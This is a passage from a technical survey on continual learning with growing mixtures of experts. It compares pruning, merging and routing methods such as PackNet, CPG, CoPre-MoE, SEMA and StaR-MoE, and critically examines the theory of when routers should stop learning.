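Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, then trained it on three collections of photographs in turn, pruning 75% of the weights each time. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

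| Task | New classifier on old features | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

PackNet came within 2.5 points of separate networks on every task while using 595 MB instead of 2,173 MB. Pruning raises each task's error only once, and that error does not change when later tasks arrive.

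Later tasks are also at a disadvantage because they have fewer weights to train. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights in the layers that PackNet prunes. If the first task frees half of them and each later task keeps a quarter of the weights available to it, the $k$-th added task has $67 \times 0.75^{\,k-1}$ million weights available, or 67 million for the first, 38 million for the third and 5 million for the tenth. With these settings, the error on cars was 16.00% when they were added first and 19.91% when they were added third. Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first, which is impossible if the stream determines the order.

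PackNet also needs a task label at test time to choose a mask, the record of which weights belong to a task. The first task must run without the weights that later tasks added, so the network cannot compute every task's answer in one pass. For example, if the first task's weights give a unit an input of 2 and the second task's weights add −3, the total is −1 and the unit outputs zero, from which the network cannot recover the 2. A label-free version would have to try each mask in a separate pass and then identify the task, which raises the same difficulties as routing.

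Pruning whole filters would allow a single pass, because the old filters could run without input from the new ones. But Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of the filters without seriously reducing ImageNet accuracy, and nearly all of those were in the last layers. The error on birds was then 35.73%, barely better than with a new classifier on the old features.

Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*, modified PackNet to select which frozen weights each new task uses and to enlarge the network when the free weights are not enough. The designer sets an accuracy goal for each task. Their method, CPG, then trains the free weights together with a binary mask over the frozen ones. If accuracy falls short of the goal, CPG adds filters and tries again. Once it reaches the goal, it prunes the new weights a few at a time,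 retraining after each cut, for as long as accuracy stays high enough.

Hung and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, with the task label available at test time. PAE, an earlier method from the same team, expands the network but always uses all the old weights.

| Method | Mean accuracy over the tasks | Weights, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.5% | 1 |
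| PAE | 77.1% | 2 |
| CPG | 80.9% | 1.5 |
| Separate networks | 78.8% | 20 |

CPG beat PAE with fewer weights, so choosing among the old weights helped more than having more of them. More than a quarter of CPG's weights were still free at the end. The same team ran DEN, which retrains some old weights, on this stream. DEN's accuracy on the first task fell as later tasks arrived, especially after the fifteenth, although Yoon and colleagues had seen no such decline on digits.

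The weight count again leaves out the masks. PackNet's masks are small because each task uses all the weights from earlier tasks, so the system only records which task introduced each weight. Five bits per weight are enough for 20 tasks. In CPG, each task can use a different subset of the earlier weights, so the masks can take up to 19 bits per weight. Including masks, output layers and normalisation parameters, CPG's model was 2.16 times the size of the original network, compared with 20 times for separate networks.

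Setting the accuracy goals requires extra training. In the run that scored 80.9%, Hung and colleagues set the goal for each task to the average accuracy of five other networks they had fine-tuned on that task. A task-free learner cannot prepare such goals, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that CPG assumes clear task boundaries.

### Removing whole experts

A task-free learner may create two experts for the same kind of data, and one of them is then unnecessary. Lee and colleagues look for such duplicates in CN-DPM by computing each expert's log-likelihood for every example from 1 to $N$. This gives each expert a vector $\ell_k$ of $N$ numbers, and the similarity of two experts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

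$$s(k,k') = \frac{\ell_k \cdot \ell_{k'}}{\lVert \ell_k \rVert\, \lVert \ell_{k'} \rVert}$$

If two experts' similarity exceeds a threshold, CN-DPM deletes the one with less data and adds its example count to the other's. On Split-MNIST, a deliberately high concentration parameter produced seven experts. Pruning with a threshold of 0.9 removed two of them and lowered accuracy from 87.07% to 86.01%. CN-DPM scores about 93% with a better-chosen parameter that avoids the surplus experts, so pruning did not make up for creating too many.

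The threshold of 0.9 has no general meaning, because the similarity between experts depends on the scale used for pixel brightness. If one expert gives two images log-likelihoods of −350 and −900, and another gives them −900 and −350, the experts specialise in different images and their similarity is 0.68. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 subtracts about 4,344 from the log density of every MNIST image. This raises their similarity to 0.99, and the rule would delete one of them.

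A more basic difficulty is that the comparison needs examples CN-DPM has already discarded. Recent examples are a poor substitute because they may not distinguish the experts. For instance, an expert on 0s and 1s and an expert on 2s and 3s may both assign very low likelihoods to 8s, so they could look alike on a batch of 8s. A small sample from the whole stream would work better. CN-DPM could also compare the experts on labelled images generated by each of them. This would avoid storing examples, but the comparison would depend on the quality of the images.

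*Guided by the Experts* (2025) proves that, for ordinary mixtures of experts outside continual learning, a greedy procedure can remove every unused expert and keep every necessary one. The procedure deletes experts one by one until a further deletion no longer improves the loss. But it measures that loss on the full data distribution, which a continual learner no longer has.

Deleting an expert may also free little memory. In CN-DPM, later experts use the hidden features of earlier ones, so the layers that compute those features must stay as long as any later expert needs them. The demonstration deleted the third and sixth experts, both of which had later experts after them. Unless those later experts were retrained, CN-DPM could discard little more than the deleted experts' output layers and image decoders. Lee and colleagues report no parameter count after the deletion.

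### Merging experts

Merging tries to keep some of what both experts learned. *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (2026) notes that merging everything into one fixed-size network eventually exhausts its capacity, while adding an expert for every task ignores what the tasks have in common.

The simplest way to share is to let a new task reuse an old module. Gok Yildirim and colleagues tried this with PAM when the average features of two tasks were close, using distillation to protect the old task. With one shared module among the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy was 90.08%. With a slightly looser threshold, a second pair of tasks shared a module, and accuracy fell to 76.16%. The second pair could not have caused the whole 14-point drop alone, since two tasks make up only 10% of the classes. Perhaps the shared module became overconfident on other tasks'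 images, so their batches were sent to it. The saving was about 600,000 parameters.

Woo, Park and Kim (2026), in *COMET*, decide after each task whether to keep the new expert or merge it into an old one. Each expert is a complete small vision-language model with about 58 million parameters. The decision comes from a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices. It scores each possible merge on the new expert's accuracy, the compatibility of the two experts, the estimated damage, the pressure on capacity and the number of experts that the old one has already absorbed. COMET merges if the best score is above a threshold, which it also adjusts over time. Woo and colleagues compared this policy with three simpler ones on a stream of ten image datasets:

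| Policy | Experts at the end | Stored parameters | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 10 | 667 million | 87.3% |
| COMET | 8 | 551 million | 88.1% |
| Random | 3 | 261 million | 69.1% |
| Always merge | 1 | 145 million | 58.4% |

Two well-chosen merges saved 17% of the storage without lowering accuracy. The small gain over keeping every expert may be due to chance, since the gap in accuracy averaged over the whole stream was only 0.3 points, and changing the order of the datasets moved COMET's score by about two. The random policy made more merges as well as worse ones, so its low score doesn't show how many experts a careful policy could merge without losing accuracy. A fairer test would also reduce COMET to three experts.

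The bandit is hard to assess because it has at most nine decisions to learn from over ten tasks. According to the method's detailed description, its reward is accuracy on held-out images from the current task. This doesn't directly measure what a merge does to the older task, whose data are no longer available. COMET estimates that damage from indirect signals, some of which come from a fixed pool of unlabelled image-text pairs.

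Merging LoRA adapters requires less data, because the system can combine their matrices by calculation. In *CoPre-MoE*, Hu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) first tested how much such experts overlap in LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. They trained several experts for each of six tasks, then replaced the ones that overlapped most with their closest counterparts from other tasks. The score on a captioning task hardly changed, from 57.39 to 57.41, but on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of objects, it fell from 88.93 to 79.80. Even the experts that overlapped most were therefore only partly interchangeable.

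CoPre-MoE trains four rank-4 experts per task. From the second task onwards, it merges two of them into a shared pool of four at each task boundary. For each input feature of a layer, it has recorded $s_m$, the feature's total squared size over the data of expert $m$. If $D_m$ is the matrix that expert $m$ adds to the layer, the merged matrix is

$$\overline{D} = \sum_m D_m\, \mathrm{diag}(w_m), \qquad w_m = \frac{s_m}{\sum_{m'} s_{m'}}$$

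where the division applies to each feature separately. If a feature's total was 9 for one expert and 1 for the other, the first expert contributes 90% of the merged response to it. Two rank-4 matrices can add up to a matrix of rank 8, so CoPre-MoE then keeps only the four strongest directions. It tries different pairings and chooses those that distort the experts least, giving more weight to pool members that already represent several experts.

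The other two experts stay separate but share most of their parameters. CoPre-MoE writes each one as $UCV$. All such experts share $U$ and $V$, and each has its own 16 × 16 matrix $C$. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this reduces each expert's private parameters from 32,768 to 256.

With the published settings, 24 uncompressed experts would have about 232 million parameters. CoPre-MoE used 78.12 million. About 77 million of these are in the shared pool and the matrices $U$ and $V$, which stay the same size however many tasks arrive. Its average score after six tasks was 73.93, with backward transfer of −0.10, so it forgot almost nothing. SAME, the best competing method, scored 67.12 with 73.29 million parameters.

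The details of the merging explain little of that lead. When Hu and colleagues replaced the feature-by-feature weights with equal averaging, the score fell only to 72.77. Assigning experts to the shared or the private group by a fixed rule lowered it to 72.42. Both versions still beat SAME by more than five points. The experiments don't include a version that keeps all 24 experts intact, so they don't show how much the compression lowers accuracy.

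*CART* (2026) limits the number of experts and merges the most similar ones whenever a new task exceeds that limit. It also works from stored statistics, but it measures similarity by the experts' input distributions, whereas CoPre-MoE compares what the experts do to their inputs. Input similarity can be a poor guide when two tasks involve similar material but need different answers. *CART* weights each expert by its number of training examples, so an expert with 9,000 examples counts nine times as much as one with 1,000, even for features that only the smaller task used.

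Under a fixed size limit, each task gets less room as the stream grows. CoPre-MoE compresses its private experts again at every task boundary, starting from the approximations left by earlier rounds. Hu and colleagues tested it on streams of six or eight tasks, which may be too few for approximation errors to build up.

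## What does theory say about how many experts are needed and when the router should stop learning?

Growing systems often create more experts than they need and then prune or merge the surplus. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how many are needed by analysing a simple case, linear regression, in which a fixed number of experts learns a stream of recurring tasks. It also proves that, under its training rule, the router must eventually stop learning or it will undo the experts' specialisation.

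### Recurring tasks and linear experts

In each round, the model receives a dataset from a task drawn at random from a fixed pool of $N$. A hidden vector $w_n$ of $d$ numbers defines task $n$, and the correct answer for an input $x$ is $x^\top w_n$, without noise. Each dataset has $s$ inputs, fewer than $d$, so many different vectors fit it perfectly. One input points in a direction unique to the task, called its feature signal $v_n$. The other inputs are random, with the same distribution for every task.

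The $M$ experts are also vectors, and all start at zero. The router computes a linear score for each expert from the sum of the inputs, adds a random number between 0 and $\lambda$ to each score so that it tries different experts, and sends the whole dataset to the expert with the highest total (top-1 routing). It receives no task labels, but the data arrive already divided into datasets, each from a single task.

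The chosen expert then moves to the nearest vector that fits the new data perfectly:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_t (X_t^\top X_t)^{-1}(y_t - X_t^\top w_{t-1})$$

The columns of $X_t$ are the inputs, and $y_t$ contains their target outputs. The inputs span only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions, so on average the update leaves a fraction $r = 1 - s/d$ of the squared distance to $w_n$. Li and colleagues used $d = 10$ and $s = 6$ in their simulations, so $r = 0.4$.

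### Why a single expert fails

The error on a task is the squared distance between the expert and the task's hidden vector. For one expert, Li and colleagues give the expected error after $T$ rounds as

$$\mathbb{E}[G_T] = \frac{r^T}{N}\sum_{n} \lVert w_n\rVert^2 + \frac{1-r^T}{N^2}\sum_{n\neq n'}\lVert w_n-w_{n'}\rVert^2$$

The first term, which measures what the expert has yet to learn, shrinks toward zero, while the second, which measures the conflict between tasks, grows to its full size.

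If two tasks have vectors of length 1 at right angles, the average squared length is 1. The squared distance between the vectors is 2 and appears twice in the second sum, so that factor is 4/4 = 1. The total error is $r^T + (1 - r^T) = 1$ for every $T$. An untrained expert also has an error of 1, so even endless training does not reduce the error on average.

This formula is exact for a task freshly drawn from the pool. Li and colleagues apply it to the tasks of past rounds, but each of those tasks also trained the expert, so the case is slightly different. A direct calculation for the two tasks gives $1 - (1-r^T)/T$, which is 0.4 after one round and tends to 1. The discrepancy is more serious for forgetting. Their formula gives zero forgetting in this example, but the expert's error on a task is about 0.4 just after training on it and later rises back towards 1, so forgetting tends to 0.6.

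### How routing separates the tasks

The router learns by gradient descent on two losses. The first is the locality loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{loc}}_t = \sum_{m} \pi_m \,\lVert w_t^{(m)} - w_{t-1}^{(m)} \rVert$$

where $\pi_m$ is the softmax weight of expert $m$. Only the chosen expert moves, so the loss is its weight times the distance it moved. A familiar task moves the expert very little. An unfamiliar one moves it far, and the loss then lowers that expert's score for the task.

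The second is a load-balancing loss, $\alpha M \sum_m f_m P_m$, which discourages the router from relying on a few experts. Here $f_m$ is the share of past datasets that went to expert $m$, and $P_m$ is the sum of that expert's weights over the rounds when the router chose it, divided by the total number of rounds.

For about the first $T_1 = M/\eta$ rounds, where $M$ is the number of experts and $\eta$ is the router's step size, load balancing dominates and the experts explore. Each expert then specializes in one task. With ten experts and the step size of 0.5 used in the simulations, exploration takes about 20 rounds.

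Under the update rule, specialising helps because an expert's remaining error is multiplied by $r$ each time its own task returns, so five visits at $r = 0.4$ reduce it to about 1% of its starting value. The proof relies on a stronger claim, that an expert stops moving as soon as its task repeats. This doesn't follow when $s < d$, because new inputs reveal directions that the earlier ones missed. The simulations would hardly expose this problem, because Li and colleagues made each feature signal a multiple of the hidden vector itself, which lets an untrained expert recover its first task exactly from one dataset.

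The published error bound is also weaker than this simple argument. For the two orthogonal tasks, the bound for many experts is again 1, so the theorem guarantees only an error below 1.

The theorem on forgetting needs careful reading too. Write $\bar F(t)$ for the expected forgetting at round $t$. When there are more experts than tasks, its value after exploration is

$$\bar F(t) = \bar F(T_1) \cdot \frac{T_1 - 1}{t - 1}$$

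Average forgetting decays towards zero only because the average covers more and more rounds. If it is 0.5 at round 20, it is 0.048 at round 200, even though the damage from the first 19 rounds is unchanged. The measure also tests each old dataset on the expert that originally received it, so it leaves out routing drift at test time, when the router might send the same data to a different expert.

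### Why the router has to stop

The locality and load-balancing losses both lower the score of the expert that the router has just chosen and raise the scores of the others. Early on, the chosen expert's score falls more after a wrong choice than after a right one, because the locality loss adds to the reduction. Once the experts have specialised and the router chooses correctly, the locality loss almost vanishes but the load-balancing loss does not, so each time a task arrives, the right expert's score lead on that task shrinks slightly.

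Li and colleagues proved that this eventually closes the gaps between all the experts' scores. With ten experts and the settings of the simulations, their result predicts clear gaps between the scores of specialists in different tasks at round 26 and almost none at round 40. The random numbers then determine the routing. If they lie between 0 and 0.3, an expert that leads by 0.5 always wins, but one that leads by 0.1 loses to a given competitor about 22% of the time, and each such mistake trains an expert on the wrong task.

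The remedy is to freeze the router permanently once every expert has been marked as settled. After exploration, the algorithm marks an expert as settled when its score is close to the chosen expert's.

However, whether the router needs to stop learning depends on the form of the load-balancing loss. In the usual version, $P_m$ averages an expert's weight over all inputs, including those routed to other experts. The weights always sum to one, so this loss has zero gradient when all experts get equal use. The version here counts an expert's weight only when the router chooses that expert, so it keeps penalising correct choices even when the load is even. Switching off load balancing after exploration might preserve the specialisation while leaving the router able to react to new tasks. The published experiments don't test this.

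Evidence from large models doesn't support a general rule that routers must stop learning. Thérien (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training of MoEs*, found that routers in 2-billion-parameter language models with ordinary load balancing were surprisingly robust to shifts in the data, even without replay. But router drift can still cause some forgetting. When *SAME* (2026) isolated its effect by freezing the first task's experts and features, accuracy on that task fell by up to 2.1%. *SAME* therefore restricts router updates to directions relevant to the current task. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) also favours limiting the router's updates over freezing it, because a frozen router kept the experts from adapting. It penalises changes in the router's scores during the transition between tasks.

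Freezing the router may not keep routing constant in a deep network. In the linear model, the router receives the raw inputs, so once its weights stop changing, it sends the same input to the same expert. In a network with several expert layers, the router receives features computed by lower layers. *GRIP* (2026), which presents a method for removing knowledge from language models, describes how routing still shifted when the router was frozen, because training changed the experts below it.

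### How many experts are enough

In the proof by Li and colleagues, each expert settles on a task at random, and every task needs at least one expert. This is the coupon collector's problem of how many random cards a collector must buy to get one of each kind. With $N$ tasks, the theorem therefore requires on the order of $N \ln N$ experts.

"On the order of" $N \ln N$ leaves out a constant that matters when there are few tasks. For six tasks, $N \ln N$ is about 11. If 11 experts each pick a task independently and uniformly, the chance that every task gets an expert is only 36%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 27 experts. A system that created one expert whenever a new task appeared would need only six. The logarithmic factor arises because the number of experts is fixed in advance and tasks are assigned to them by chance.

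Adding experts beyond that number brings little benefit. Exploration time grows in proportion to $M$, so if ten experts need 20 rounds, 20 experts need 40. Experts that settle on the same task also split its datasets, so each improves more slowly.

When there are fewer experts than tasks, the theory assumes that the tasks form $K$ clusters of similar tasks and that the number of experts, $M$, is at least on the order of $K \ln K$. Each expert then handles one cluster and keeps shifting slightly between that cluster's tasks. If two tasks have unit vectors 10 degrees apart, the single-expert formula gives a long-run error of 0.015 for an expert they share, compared with 1 if the vectors are at right angles. Adding experts can't remove the small error within a cluster, because the router cannot distinguish such similar tasks.

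Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, derived the same logarithmic factor in a different way. They studied one fixed distribution with $m$ clusters of inputs, each with its own linear rule, and trained the router and $n$ experts together. Each expert's region of the input space starts at a random data point. They proved that about $m \log m$ experts are enough when the clusters are equally common and far apart. In their experiments, with up to 50 clusters and 100 experts, the success rate changed sharply along the $m \log m$ curve and stayed low near $n = m$, so the extra experts seem to be necessary.

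Covering rare clusters requires more experts. If one cluster supplies 1% of the data, it takes about 300 random starting points to have a 95% chance that at least one falls in it. A system that adds experts on demand would again have the advantage, provided it recognises the rare data as new.

Candocia and colleagues also found that load balancing hurt training. With 16 experts for six clusters, training succeeded every time when the clusters were equally common and 85% of the time when they weren't. Strong balancing penalties cut both rates to between 25% and 45%. Without a penalty, the router came to rely on about as many experts as there were clusters, and the rest could be removed without retraining. With a strong penalty, nearly all 16 had to be kept. Li and colleagues need some pressure to spread the experts out because they start them all at zero, whereas the random starting points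 in Candocia and colleagues' analysis already do this.

### What the experiments show

The main simulation ran for 2,000 rounds on six tasks in three clusters, with 1, 5, 10 or 20 experts. In runs where the router stopped learning, forgetting and error rose during exploration and then fell almost to zero for every model with several experts. The model with 20 experts took longer than the one with 10 and ended no better. In runs where the router kept learning, both measures fluctuated widely.

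Li and colleagues also replaced the linear experts with ResNet-18 image classifiers. They tested 1, 4 and 12 experts on CIFAR-10, with four image classes that recurred over 300 rounds, and again found benefits from using several experts and from stopping the router's learning. They reported exact accuracies for two harder tests with six classes each. The table adds the chance that every class gets at least one expert if the experts choose classes at random.

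| Data | Experts | Chance that every class gets an expert | Accuracy, router stopped | Accuracy, router never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | – | 17.1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 11% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 27% | 32.9% | 9.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | – | 17.4% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 11% | 37.6% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 27% | 28.3% | 10.3% |

Stopping the router's learning made a large difference in all four comparisons, and without it several experts did worse than one. The effect of the number of experts is less clear. Ten experts beat eight on CIFAR-100 but lost to eight on Tiny ImageNet. Eight and ten are both below the theorem's threshold, so chance differences in which classes were matched to an expert could explain the reversal. The accuracies are low for six recurring classes, even for averages that include the exploration phase.

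### When the stream keeps bringing new tasks

The theory depends on several conditions that a task-free stream may not satisfy. The most restrictive is probably that each dataset must contain a feature signal that identifies its task. In the simulated datasets, five of the six inputs carry no information about the task, so the router could not choose the right expert from one of those inputs alone. It succeeds because it receives the whole dataset, including the signal, which works much like a task label.

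The number of tasks may not be well defined either. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trained a small network to imitate another whose weights changed gradually. Dividing the same stream into more or fewer tasks changed which parts of it the network retained. The designer of a method that finds task boundaries automatically must still choose a criterion, and different criteria give different boundaries. $N \ln N$ therefore has no fixed value for such a stream. A Dirichlet process prior, by contrast, lets the expected number of experts grow with the amount of data.

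A fixed pool also makes it safe to stop training the router. Suppose a frozen router receives a seventh task and sends it to an expert that has fully learned an old one. If the two tasks' hidden vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, a single update with $r = 0.4$ raises the error on the old task from 0 to 1.2 and leaves an error of 0.8 on the new one. The expert is now worse at its old task than an untrained expert. Adding a seventh expert doesn't help unless the router can learn when to use it. Training only the new expert's part of the router would leave the old experts' scores unchanged, but the new expert could still score higher than the old ones on their own data. Some systems keep training the router and then realign its choices for old inputs.

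A router that keeps learning has the opposite problem if it has become too confident, because an expert with a very small weight can take a long time to regain a useful one. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses how long this recovery takes. With two experts and a steady signal favouring the weaker one, the time is inversely proportional to its starting weight, so an expert that starts at 0.001 needs about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01. This is a good reason to give a new expert a competitive score from the start. Candocia and colleagues saw a related effect when the clusters were far apart. An expert's region could not cross the gap to a cluster that no region covered, so success depended on where the regions started.

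There is still little theory about growing sets of experts. Candocia, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Continual Learning*, argue that a fixed mixture cannot adapt to completely new tasks, and they add experts as such tasks arise, but their evidence comes from simulations. *MoRe* (2026) argues that the choice between reusing a module and adding one becomes principled if the data determine the modules uniquely, a condition it studies for sequential data. *Dynamic Mixture-of-Experts for Incremental Graph Learning* (2025) comes closest to a theorem about growth, proving that a growing mixture with a router can always match a version that simply adds up the experts' outputs, and can beat it when each block of data follows its own normal distribution. The proof shows that suitable router weights exist, but not that training finds them or that they persist when another expert is added.

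Other theoretical work is more realistic, but only in one respect at a time. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) covers nonlinear experts, but on one fixed distribution. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) bounds forgetting with convex losses instead of linear regression, but for a single learner that sees each example once. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a single neural network and finds that forgetting may persist unless its width, data and training time grow suitably with the number of tasks, so using one network doesn't avoid the need for growth. These results are even further from the language models that now use mixtures of experts, because the earlier analyses include neither attention nor sequences of discrete tokens, as *A theoretical model for task routing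 in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) points out.

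## How are experts added to a frozen vision model?

The theory assumes that experts learn everything from the stream. Most recent vision systems instead add adapters to a frozen backbone that can already recognise a thousand or more kinds of object. This backbone is usually ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 84 million parameters that processes an image in 12 layers. It also processes an extra vector, the class token, which collects information about the whole image. An adapter may need only about 25,000 parameters per layer.

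The router and the final classifier can still cause forgetting when the backbone and the old adapters are frozen. All the expert systems described here are given the task boundaries during training, but they choose experts at test time without a task label.

### What the backbone can do without experts

The simplest way to use a frozen backbone is to average the feature vectors of each class into a prototype and assign a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Later classes cannot change earlier prototypes, because each prototype depends only on images of its own class and the backbone always gives the same features for the same image. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023) named this baseline SimpleCIL. It also proposed a stronger version, first called ADAM and later APER, which trains an adapter on the first task, freezes it, and then only computes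 prototypes.

Prototype classifiers can compete with far more elaborate methods. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared a classifier based on class averages from a frozen ResNet-18 with DSDM, a continual learner that uses the same backbone. The prototype classifier did slightly better on CIFAR-10, clearly better on CORe50, and worse on CIFAR-100. A system that adds experts should therefore have to beat a prototype classifier on the same backbone, as well as other systems that train.

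### The forerunner: one router per task

In *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters*, Yu, Zhuge and colleagues (2024) added experts to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with the names of the possible classes. Their system, MoE-Adapters, puts 22 LoRA experts in every layer. Each task gets its own router, which picks two experts. After each task, the system freezes the experts its router used most, and later tasks can use these experts but not change them. At test time, a set of autoencoders chooses the router, much as in Expert Gate. If all the autoencoders reconstruct an image poorly, the system uses the original CLIP for that image.

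On a sequence of 11 image datasets, MoE-Adapters reached 85.0% final accuracy, compared with 83.6% for ZSCL, which retrains all of CLIP. Having separate routers mattered more than having many experts. Two experts with 11 routers reached 77.9%, while 22 experts with one shared router reached 66.2%, barely better than the 65.3% of CLIP without further training.

This test was task-incremental, so the system chose only among the classes of the image's own dataset. For their class-incremental tests, Yu and colleagues used a single router with two experts instead of separate routers. On CIFAR-100 split into ten steps, this smaller version reached 77.52% accuracy, compared with 65.92% for CLIP without further training.

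### SEMA: a new adapter only where the features look new

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning*, used a single router per layer and let it grow. Their system, SEMA, also decides for each layer whether a new task needs an adapter at all. If $x$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward part of a layer, called the MLP, the output is

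$$x_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_k(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x\,W^{\text{down}}_k)\,W^{\text{up}}_k$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th adapter and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The weights come from the router, $w = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{\text{mix}})$, which has one column of parameters for each adapter.

Each adapter has a partner, an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the features on which the adapter trained. SEMA records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the reconstruction error $r_k$ during that training. When a new task arrives, it computes a z-score for every autoencoder in the layer:

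$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

SEMA adds a new adapter to a layer only if all the z-scores are above a threshold. Suppose a layer has two autoencoders, one with a mean error of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the other with 0.30 and 0.10. If new features give errors of 0.35 and 0.36, the z-scores are 3.0 and 0.6. With a threshold of 1, SEMA adds nothing, because the features are similar enough to those the second autoencoder was trained on. If the second error were 0.45, its z-score would be 1.5 and SEMA would add an adapter.

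The z-score makes errors comparable across autoencoders whose normal errors differ. But the paper describes the test sometimes for single inputs and sometimes for batches, and the two versions would behave very differently. If errors are normally distributed, about 16% of familiar inputs have errors more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a single-input test with a threshold near 1 would be triggered on almost every task. In the experiments, thresholds above 1.5 almost stopped expansion, which suggests that SEMA averages over batches.

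During the first pass over a new task's data, SEMA checks whether each layer that may expand needs an adapter, starting with the shallowest. If a layer needs one, SEMA trains the adapter before testing the deeper layers again, since their inputs have changed. Each layer gains at most one adapter per task. After training, SEMA freezes the new adapter, its autoencoder and its router column. During later tasks, the only router columns SEMA trains are the newest ones.

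In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues let only the last layer expand and trained on VTAB, which has 50 classes from five domains. SEMA added adapters for satellite images, textures and pets. It added none for land cover, where it mostly used the satellite adapter, or for flowers, where it relied more on the pet adapter.

In the main experiments, the last three layers could expand. The table gives final accuracy. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ImageNet models tend to misclassify. The adapter counts are derived from the published parameter totals and include the first task's adapters in the three expandable layers.

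| Dataset | Tasks | SimpleCIL | ADAM | SEMA | SEMA's adapters | One per task and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76.21% | 85.62% | 86.98% | about 15 | 30 |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 61.35% | 69.10% | 74.53% | about 14 | 60 |
| ImageNet-A | 20 | 49.24% | 49.24% | 53.32% | about 12 | 60 |
| VTAB | 5 | 83.61% | 83.61% | 89.64% | about 12 | 15 |

Adding an adapter for every task in all three layers gave slightly lower accuracy than SEMA on all four datasets, so omitting some adapters did not reduce SEMA's accuracy. However, the published totals exclude the autoencoders, which the system must keep to detect new data.

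On CIFAR-100, SEMA did only slightly better than ADAM, which adapts only to the first task. SEMA beat ADAM by four to six points on the other three datasets, where later tasks differ more from the data used to train the backbone and the first adapter.

The evidence that the router finds the right adapter is weaker. On ImageNet-A, SEMA scored 50.56% when it used only the adapter with the highest weight, and 50.36% when it picked one either at random or by the smallest reconstruction error. The same three methods scored 88.61%, 88.51% and 88.53% on VTAB. Mixing all the adapters with learned weights scored about three points higher on ImageNet-A and one point higher on VTAB, so SEMA's adapters seem to work better in combination than as individual specialists.

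### Why new experts disturb old images

Freezing the old router columns keeps the old experts' scores fixed for a given input, but adding an expert still lowers their weights, because softmax divides a total weight of one among all the experts. Suppose an image gives two experts scores of 2 and 0, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a later task adds a third expert that also scores 2 on this image, the weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The first expert loses almost half its weight to an expert that never trained on such images.

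The ratio between the two old experts is unchanged, but their joint share has dropped from 1 to 0.53, and the rest of the adapter output is now noise for the old task. Top-2 selection doesn't prevent this, because it would drop the second expert and give the first and third 0.5 each.

Later experts reduce the first expert's weight even if they aren't particularly suited to the image, and the effect grows as more are added. Ten later experts that all score 0 would cut the first expert's weight from 0.88 to 0.40. To hold a new expert to 1% of the weight, its score on the old image would have to be about −2.5, but training doesn't push the score that low because the old images are no longer available.

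Routing can drift even when the old part of the router does not change. In *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this in SEMA, where an expert added in a later expansion received weight on images from the first task.

### StaR-MoE: reminding the router of old classes

Guo and colleagues' remedy, StaR-MoE, keeps training the whole router but also trains it to route the old classes as it did before. For each task, it adds one expert to each of the last six layers, then freezes those experts after the task. It uses the top two experts for each image. The router in each layer takes the class token as input.

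After each task, StaR-MoE stores the mean and variance of each component of the class token, along with the average routing weights, for every class at every expandable layer. During later tasks, it draws artificial class tokens from a normal distribution with that mean and variance and feeds them only to the router, so it doesn't need old images.

The target for an old class is its old routing weights, with zeros for all the experts that arrived later. In the example above, the target would be (0.88, 0.12, 0). The alignment loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the target $\hat P_c$ and the current weights $P$:

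$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{c \in \text{old}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde z_c}\Big[\sum_j \hat P_{c,j} \log \frac{\hat P_{c,j}}{P_j(\tilde z_c)}\Big]$$

where $\tilde z_c$ is an artificial token for class $c$. With current weights of (0.47, 0.06, 0.47), the old class contributes 0.63 to the loss. If training pushes the new expert's weight on that class down to 0.05 and leaves the old experts in proportion, the contribution falls to 0.05. The router can still give the new expert a high weight on new images, as long as their tokens look different from the old ones.

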